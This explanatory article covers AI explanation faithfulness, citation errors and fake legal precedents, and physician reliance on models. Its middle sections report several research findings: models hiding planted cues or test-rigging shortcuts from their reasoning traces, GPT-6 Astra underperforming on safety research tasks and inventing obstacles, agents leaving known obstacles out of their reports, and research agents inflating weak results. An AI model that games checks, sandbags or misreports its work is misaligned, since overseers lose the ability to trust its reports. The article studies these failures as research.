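- "What have you assumed about my location, my situation and what I want?"
- "If the answer depends on something I haven't told you, ask me before you start."
- "Is anything in my question mistaken?"

The first of these is useful because it asks for facts the user can check. If the model replies that the deadline depends on whether the decision came from a court or a government agency, the user can look at the letter. The model's list may be incomplete, and it may not match the assumptions that shaped the answer, because a model's account of its own reasoning is not always accurate. Asking whether the question is mistaken can also prompt the false objections that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen describe, so the user still needs to check the premise when the model objects to it.

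After answering a model's clarifying questions, a user can check the reply against each original requirement, starting with the topics the questions covered. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants could prompt users to do this, but they have not tested whether users would then catch more errors.

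## Whether explanations and work reports show what shaped an answer

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to explain it. The explanation can be a good argument for the answer without accurately describing what produced it. Suppose someone asks which of two phones to buy and mentions that a friend loves phone B. The model recommends phone B, and the explanation it gives is that phone B's battery lasts longer. That may be true and a good reason to buy the phone. But if the model would have recommended phone A had the user not mentioned the friend, the explanation omits the friend's opinion, which decided the recommendation.

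Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what shaped the answer. For example, "I picked B because your friend likes it" is a faithful explanation if the friend's preference influenced the answer, even though it is a poor argument for B.

Models generate explanations the way they generate any other text, and nothing guarantees that an explanation matches the computation behind the answer. Claude's false claim to have calculated a cosine was unfaithful in this sense. A reasoning trace can also omit something in the question that affected the answer, though it might seem more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards because the model writes it first and can draw on it for the answer.

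### The planted-cue test

Researchers can't easily tell what caused an answer by inspecting a large network, so they introduce a possible cause themselves. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a cue such as "A professor told me it's C", and select the cases where the answer switches to C. The cue probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts their finding that text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention that text. Later work documented reasoning models that used a hint in a question while denying they had seen one.

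Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the trace 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Claude's omissions were not just due to brevity, since its traces were about 1.4 times as long when they left the hint out and often worked through the options one by one. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often made up false justifications for those answers, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

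When models mention hints so rarely, a trace that doesn't mention one is weak evidence that no hint affected the answer. Suppose a hint affects 20% of a model's answers, and the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. If a trace doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint affected the answer is still 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. If the model mentioned the hint in 90% of the cases it affected, that chance would be about 2%.

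The planted-cue test can make explanations look less faithful than they are. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, and a trace that omits the cue is then correct. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava make the more basic objection that a cue can influence the written steps, and those steps can lead to the answer, even if the model never names the cue. The trace is then incomplete, but its steps helped produce the answer. Exame reports that, for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that had failed the planted-cue test.

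One way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to alter that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, corrupted it or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the text. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

### Results from 2026

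Earlier planted-cue studies covered two to four models each and mostly put the cue in the user's message, but assistants now also read e-mails, notes and web pages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each task invited the model to take a position, for example on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and contained a cue to the user's views. The cue either stated the user's preference or left the model to infer it. It appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as e-mails or browsing history.

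The researchers looked at answers that matched the preference and counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. This is stricter than counting mentions of the preference, because a model can write that the user is conservative without writing that it will slant its answer.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed a related gap, in how often they followed a preference without recording the decision, by at most 7 points. An assistant that finds a user's opinions in old e-mails could therefore slant its advice towards those opinions and leave little sign of this in the trace.

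The absolute rates are less certain than the direction of the gaps. Each issue had two sides, and answers matched the user's preference in only 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Some of those matches must have been coincidences, where the model made no decision to follow the preference that its trace could record. If models acted on cues from tools less often, coincidences could also explain part of the gap. The rates also depended on which language model marked the traces.

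The main change in the newest commercial models is how well they can control what they write in a reasoning trace. OpenAI tested this on more than 13,000 tasks by instructing models to modify their reasoning. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when researchers told it they were monitoring the trace.

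GPT-6 Astra also needs written reasoning less. Transformer reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found the model could solve, without writing any reasoning, mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour. For such problems, there may be no reasoning trace to read. These results measure something different from Anthropic's 25%, so they don't show whether newer models are more or less likely to admit using hints.

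### How training affects what models admit

Developers read traces partly to catch models that take shortcuts, such as rigging a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes 2025 OpenAI research on a model that ended tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the trace caught 95%.

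A model that is penalized whenever its trace reveals a shortcut can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. When OpenAI penalized another model's reasoning in training, the model cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer wrote about cheating in its traces.

Google applied such a penalty by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the company's longer safety report. The accident affected a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

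The table shows what this would mean for a model that initially took 1,000 shortcuts, if that number rose by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the trace | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Unmentioned shortcuts quadruple in this example. Someone who counted only the shortcut-related terms in the traces would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Those terms stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring system could no longer see the model's reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

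Grading a model's reasoning during training does not always do measurable damage. OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this conclusion, saying that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The effect probably depends on how much pressure training puts on the reasoning, which a user cannot know for a given chatbot.

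### Reports of finished work

Agents can now work for hours, and the user may read only the final report. That report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If a user asks an agent to compare sales across 12 regional files and one file is missing, a correct analysis of the other 11 will look complete unless the agent says that one was missing.

OpenAI found omissions of this kind in two models it released in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety document, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls these "known obstacles", so the models were aware of them. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding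 agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, but people who use the models in other software may not get that protection.

The problem had already contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less reliable at explaining what it had done during a task.

On safety research tasks, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself, according to OpenAI researchers quoted by Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In a coding test, it completed about 10% of the required items when researchers presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented matched tasks as capabilities work. In most of the sessions that first drew attention to the problem, the trace contained no obvious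 decision to underperform, so reading it would not have exposed the false report.

A model has more room to make weak results look good in a research paper. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised processors to try to invent a training technique that matched a recent human one neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, while Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models still made misleading claims that implied success.

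Both had rerun nearly identical experiments, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a method has no effect and its scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

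The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye note that none of this was directly untrue. They found the problems by checking the results and the transcripts, which showed that both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.

In another study, from July 2026, agents had six days to answer questions from unpublished research papers. The original researchers reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both. One reviewer said the writing was so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents also ran their drafts through several automated reviewing tools and cited the most lenient one in their final reports. The agents in both studies failed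 at very hard tasks, so the results don't show how often reports on routine or successful work mislead.

### Explanations that a user can check

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful, because a user can check its steps however the model reached the answer. A mathematical proof is valid if each step follows, even if the model guessed the result and wrote the proof afterwards. A tenant who reads in a chatbot's answer that clause 14 allows them to leave early can check clause 14. Even the false justifications in Anthropic's experiment could be checked this way. They supported wrong answers, so each must have contained a false statement or a faulty step that someone who knew the subject could have found.

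This defence is weaker when a question has no single right answer. A model can support either phone with true statements, and checking them won't reveal that it chose one to please the user. The user can run a small version of the planted-cue test by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning the friend. Answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same, so a change is stronger evidence of the friend's influence if it recurs over several attempts.

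To check a model's claims about completed work, the user needs a record that the software keeps independently of the model, such as a log of the files opened, the commands run and the results. Rereading the model's report cannot confirm, for example, that an agent opened all 12 files or ran an experiment only once.

An explanation can also make such a record harder to judge. In a simulation by the AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning trace, Exame reports. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained why the reviewer did worse with the trace, and the two models are closely related, so they may miss the same things. This result is the opposite of OpenAI's 2025 finding that reading the trace helped the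 monitor catch far more cheating. A reviewer could judge the actions before reading the explanation, although the simulation did not test whether that helps.

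## Citations as evidence, and the record in legal work

A log can show which files an agent opened, but to check whether a claim about the law or the world is true, a user needs a source outside the model. A model can generate the name of a source in the same way as the rest of its text, so the user needs to check its citations too.

### Five grades of support

An answer can back up a claim in ways that look alike on screen but differ greatly in value. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

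| Grade of support | Example | What a check would find |
|---|---|---|
| An appeal to authority with no source | "Courts have long held that tenants may do this" | Nothing to look up |
| A named source that does not exist | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT invented | No such decision |
| A real source that does not support the claim | A rule about bankruptcy appeals, cited for lawyers' duty to be truthful | The rule exists but concerns something else |
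| A real source that supports the claim | *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), cited for the "undue burden" test of abortion laws | The decision sets out the test, but the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2022 |
| A source that supports the claim and is still good authority | *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), cited for the test that replaced it | The decision sets out the current test |

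The bankruptcy example came from a court. In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, issued a notice reminding lawyers to check their filings, and cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B) where it apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B). There is no evidence that AI caused the error, according to National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations*, but a law firm and another judge repeated the wrong number. The error stayed on the court's website for more than two years. The court has since corrected it, according to National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards*.

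Checking that a source exists is quick, but it exposes only invented sources. Someone has to read the relevant passage to find out whether it supports the claim, and competent readers sometimes disagree about what a court decision means. Lawyers check whether a decision is still good authority by using a citator, a service that lists later cases citing it. Sources in other fields can also stop being valid, as when a paper is retracted or a newer medical guideline replaces an older one.

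Some fakes are partly real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) lists four kinds that the legal database Lexis plans to identify for its users: an invented citation, an invented case name with the citation of a real but unrelated case, an invented quotation from a real case, and an invented holding (the point of law a court decided) from a real case. An invented name with a real citation is easy to miss because the citation leads to a real decision. Lexis and its main rival, Westlaw, have both occasionally linked a fake case to a real one this way.

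### How retrieval works and where it fails

Many assistants search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software turns the user's question into search queries, and a search engine ranks matching documents from the web or a private collection. The software then adds passages from the best matches to the model's input, along with the question. The model writes its answer from this text and attaches citations.

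Each step can fail in a different way. If the software misreads the question, it may give a well-cited answer to a different one. The search may miss the decision that settles the matter, or find one that a higher court has overruled. An old decision on the exact point in question can match the query better than the later decision that overruled it, so even a good search engine may rank the overruled decision first.

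The search may also return a page that is itself false. In one English case, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution.

Taking passages out of documents removes their context. Judges often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and a passage that contains only the argument can read like a statement of the law. An exception may appear two pages after the rule and never reach the model.

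In the final step, the model can add a claim from its training that isn't in any of the passages, combine two passages into a conclusion that neither supports, or attach a citation to the wrong sentence. It can also name a source from memory. Software can prevent invented links by allowing only links to documents it has retrieved. The cited documents are then real, but some don't support the sentences that cite them.

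Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, trace some of these errors to citations that are too coarse. Most systems attach a source to a whole document, paragraph or sentence. If a sentence makes three claims and its source supports only one, a single link makes all three look supported. Their own software splits the answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that have no match in the papers, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. A reader who only followed the links would not notice these omissions.

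An audit of an answer therefore needs to count claims rather than links. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and gives citations for 16, and the cited passages support 12 of those. Even if every link opens a genuine page, the citations support 75% of the cited claims but only 60% of all the claims. The deep research agents that Wen and colleagues tested also left some claims without support from citations.

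### How often users have something to check

Many answers appeal to authority without giving a source. Biswas and Lin measured how often this happens in two collections of real conversations, most of them with models that are now old. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025, and the researchers used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to take part, and the researchers used those up to July 2025.

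The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs. In 368,644 of these, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Among those answers, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that referred to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

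The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers' software detected appeals to authority by matching word patterns, and only 67% of the matches in a small manual check were genuine. Correcting for this lowers the share from 31.9% to about 21%, and the ratio of appeals to addresses from 24:1 to about 16:1. The software may also have missed some appeals, which would raise these corrected figures.

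The share of answers with a web address is probably too low, because the saved records can omit links that users saw on screen. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, an AI search service, contained one. When a Perplexity answer included wording typical of a citation, the released records had no source for it 39.8% of the time.

Users visibly questioned 28.7% of the answers that could be checked. Biswas and Lin distinguish checking an answer, such as by asking "What is your source?", from challenging it by saying it is wrong or proposing another. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more likely to fall in this group (14.0%) than those that began with a writing task (5.2%).

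The 28.7% is not an estimate of how many answers people verify. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches in another window, so a user who looked up an answer, found it correct and moved on counts as accepting it without question. The data also exclude answers that got no reply. But "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it only sends the question back to the same model. A language model labeled the replies, and one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging labels they examined.

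### The first well-known case

Legal work has left a fuller record than these conversations because other people check the answers. Lawyers cite cases in a standard form, opposing lawyers have a reason to look up those cases, and judges publish what they find.

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, became the best-known early example in June 2023. Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for their false and misleading statements after the problem came to light.

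The judge attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese*, to his ruling as an example. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis then added its full text to their databases, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Both removed the text within a few days, but until then a search of either database could have returned the fake case.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on content invented by AI, usually a false citation. He also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out bare allegations and does not try to cover every false citation.

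The database held 116 cases when Willison (2025) described it in May 2025, and 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. The October figures come from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and has analysed the database's US entries. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587.

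The database is still growing, but the pace has levelled off. On these figures, it added about 5.3 cases a day between late December and mid-May, and about 5.0 a day from then until October. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that Charlotin has found a decrease in cases this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. But Vaquill counted 361 US entries involving lawyers from January to 10 October 2026, compared with 207 in all of 2025. Both could be true if new cases peaked early in 2026 and then fell, but the steady pace gives little sign of a large drop.

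Other counts also show growth. The Canadian service Courtready found 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 between January and 24 September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

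None of these counts is an error rate. A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Nobody knows how many go unnoticed. Even counts of published decisions differ: in early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached its warning to 889 and Westlaw to 797.

Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings prepared with AI, which is unknown. If that number tripled while the share containing false citations halved, the number of filings with false citations would still rise by 50%. The rising totals therefore show that courts are dealing with the problem more often, but not whether the tools or their users have become less reliable.

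### Invented cases and misused real ones

The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors by type, and Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives the results.

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 53% |
| The case exists but the filing misrepresents it | 26% |
| The quotation is false | 20% |

A lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would therefore have missed nearly half of these errors. The proportion may be even higher across all filings, including unchallenged ones, because an opponent can find an invented case by searching for its name but has to read a real one to find that it was cited for something it doesn't support.

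Checking citations with an AI system can also fail. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer cited 60 cases in a brief, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, as did a reply brief he later proposed to file.

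### Research tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers have built retrieval into their research products so answers draw on real decisions. This reduces the risk of invented cases but does not remove the other failures. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support what it said. The hallucination rates therefore include misused real cases as well as invented ones, so they do not measure the share of citations that were fake.

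Some of the questions had false premises, so the rates for routine research could be lower. The publishers have also changed their products since 2024. But even the lower figure would be a serious problem for a lawyer who relied on several answers without checking them. If each answer independently had a 17% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that ten answers contained none would be about 16%. At 33%, it would be about 2%.

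More recent court decisions show that the problem persists, but they don't show how common it is. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research assistant sold with Westlaw. The appeals court wrote that the risk of error remains even when a trusted legal company provides the tool. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers identify the tool used. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. ChatGPT's higher count doesn't show that it is less reliable, because far more lawyers may be using it.

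### Rules that require verification

Courts could already punish lawyers who cited fake cases, but in 2026 several adopted rules that specify what a person must check before signing a document.

| Court | In force | The authority exists | Quotations are accurate | The authority supports the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | 15 June 2026 | Yes | Citations must be accurate | Not stated |
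| Ontario civil courts, for written arguments | 1 September 2026 | Yes | Not stated for lawyers | Yes |
| Texas state courts | Awaiting a final order | Yes | Must not be fabricated | No |
| US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Florida Supreme Court (2026) introduced its rule partly to replace differing local requirements about disclosing AI use. Ontario's rules also cover expert witnesses, who must certify that the documents behind their opinions are authentic and that their quotations are exact, according to Mondaq's *Ontario’s New AI Rules*. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require people to verify evidence produced by AI as well as citations.

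The Tenth Circuit has gone furthest. A lawyer or self-represented party who signs a document will certify that a human independently checked all three points in the table. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) explains that the September draft covered only documents prepared with generative AI, while the final rule applies to every document. As a result, no one has to prove how an error arose. By contrast, in an Ontario case from early 2026, a written argument contained seven fake quotations attributed to real cases, and the court had to address the lawyer's claim that he had not used AI.

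No check in the table separately covers whether an authority is still good law, but existing duties may fill that gap. In October 2026, a federal judge in Brooklyn wrote in *Mercante v. Tarzia* that lawyers must read their authorities and so confirm their "existence and validity", according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026).

No one knows yet whether the new rules will reduce errors. The Fifth Circuit rejected a proposed AI certification in 2024 on the grounds that lawyers' existing duties were enough. In February 2026 it used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 for an unverified AI-assisted brief and a lack of candour about it. Supporters of the Tenth Circuit's approach reply that a list of specific checks is easier to build into daily work than a general duty of care. If the list includes checking that each case supports the point it is cited for, people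 also have to read the cases, which they might not do if they only had to check that the cases exist.

Penalties have varied widely. The judge in *Mercante* found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction. The judge in *Flycatcher* entered judgment against a lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs. In Canada, about 77% of the cases in Courtready's database ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. Among the US entries that involve lawyers and give a dollar figure, the median is $3,000.

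Several US courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest once someone noticed the fake citations. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted fake citations from a document but kept the statements of law those citations had supported. The judge called this a cover-up. The deletions left the court with unsupported statements and even less to check than before.

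Judges have made the same mistakes. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case after his or her clerk had used AI to draft an order about teaching in public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the order cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. A false citation in a court order can do more damage than one in a lawyer's brief, because it is reasonable for readers and search tools to treat the order as authoritative.

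### A false quotation in a newspaper

Errors in other professional writing seldom lead to a published ruling, so they tend to come to light one at a time. In a note that Willison quotes, The New York Times said it had updated an article after learning that a remark it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, was an AI-generated summary of his views. The summary may have been fair, but the words were not his. A reader familiar with his politics might have found nothing odd in them, and could have discovered the error only by looking for the words in a speech, interview or transcript.

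## Reliance on judgment in medicine and business

A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, and an editor can search a transcript for a quotation. A diagnosis or a business recommendation depends on weighing evidence that may conflict, and often no document states the answer. A professional who consults a model about such a question has to weigh the model's judgment against their own. They can err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice, and trials with physicians have measured both errors.

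### Physicians given flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

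| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted gap in scores was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

Those averages include the three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected scores only on the other three, the gap on those was about 28 points. The average loss would then depend on how often the advice was wrong, and with errors in 5% of cases instead of half, it would be about 1.4 points. The trial is therefore much better evidence of what happens when advice is wrong than of how much harm a typical chatbot does.

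The comparison group had error-free advice, so part of the gap may be help that the other group missed, and the trial can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include physicians without a model. They scored 42.6%, against 71.4% for those with one. The two trials' tests probably differed in difficulty or marking, because physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% in the first trial and 71.4% in the companion. The 73.3% scored by physicians with flawed advice in the first trial is therefore weak evidence that flawed advice is better than none.

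The trial had only 22 physicians in each group and six cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had received it. A second trial by the same team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy.

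### Counting both errors in one study

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured overreliance and underreliance in the same physicians, without planting errors in the assistant's answers. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it uses. In this study it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model much weaker than the best current models. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its sources, rated whether each source supported that choice, and could then change their own answer.

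Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, derived from the published counts, shows where the gain came from.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians over-relied on CORA in 17 of the 48 cases in which it was wrong, giving up a right answer. They under-relied on it in 61 of the 171 cases in which it was right, failing to correct their own mistake. Always accepting CORA's answer would have given the right answer 87.5% of the time, so on these questions the physicians lost more right answers by resisting CORA than they kept.

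Both errors, rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice, were associated with how physicians judged the citations. When physicians thought that at least one source supported CORA, they adopted its correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when a wrong recommendation seemed to have support, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when it did not. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that decides the question.

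The difference is large but comes from only 23 cases. Physicians also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its sources more favorably. Because everyone answered alone first and then again with CORA, some of the overall gain could have come from considering each case a second time.

### Models that score higher alone

Concern that physicians rely too little on language models grew after *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial from late 2023. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All the physicians in the GPT-4 group whose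 transcripts survived had used the model.

The gap between GPT-4 and the physicians probably overstates the difference in diagnostic skill. The researchers refined the prompt for the model-only runs, while the physicians wrote their own. The marking also favoured thorough written answers. Only four of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The rest were for plausible alternatives and the findings for and against them. A physician with ten minutes per case may leave out findings that a model lists in seconds.

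In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused those cases and the scoring scheme to test a version of GPT-4 set up for joint reasoning. The physician and the model each analysed the case. The model then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. One group of physicians received the model's opinion before answering, and the other received it afterwards.

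The 70 physicians scored 85% when the model answered first and 82% when it answered second. The second group had scored 75% before consulting it. The model alone scored 87% in the main analysis (median about 90%), which was not significantly better than either group. On the final diagnosis and next steps, a second opinion raised scores in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement over the earlier trial. That is plausible, but no group used an ordinary chatbot for comparison, and their participants had more experience with AI. About a third of participants in the earlier trial were first-time users, compared with 8% in this one.

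The design also had a flaw. The system told the model to ignore the physician's answer when forming its own, but the model did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the model went first. A physician who includes a diagnosis when asking a model for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back.

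Physicians scored significantly higher with a model than without one in three of the four trials below, but they did not outscore the model working alone in any of the four.

| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Companion trial in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
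| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The tests differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row. They suggest that physicians who use models on written cases lose points by relying on them too little. The scores don't justify accepting every recommendation in a clinic, where someone has to draw out the patient's history and decide which details matter before a model can analyse them. In a written case, that part of the physician's job is already done. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66.

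### Advice in working clinics

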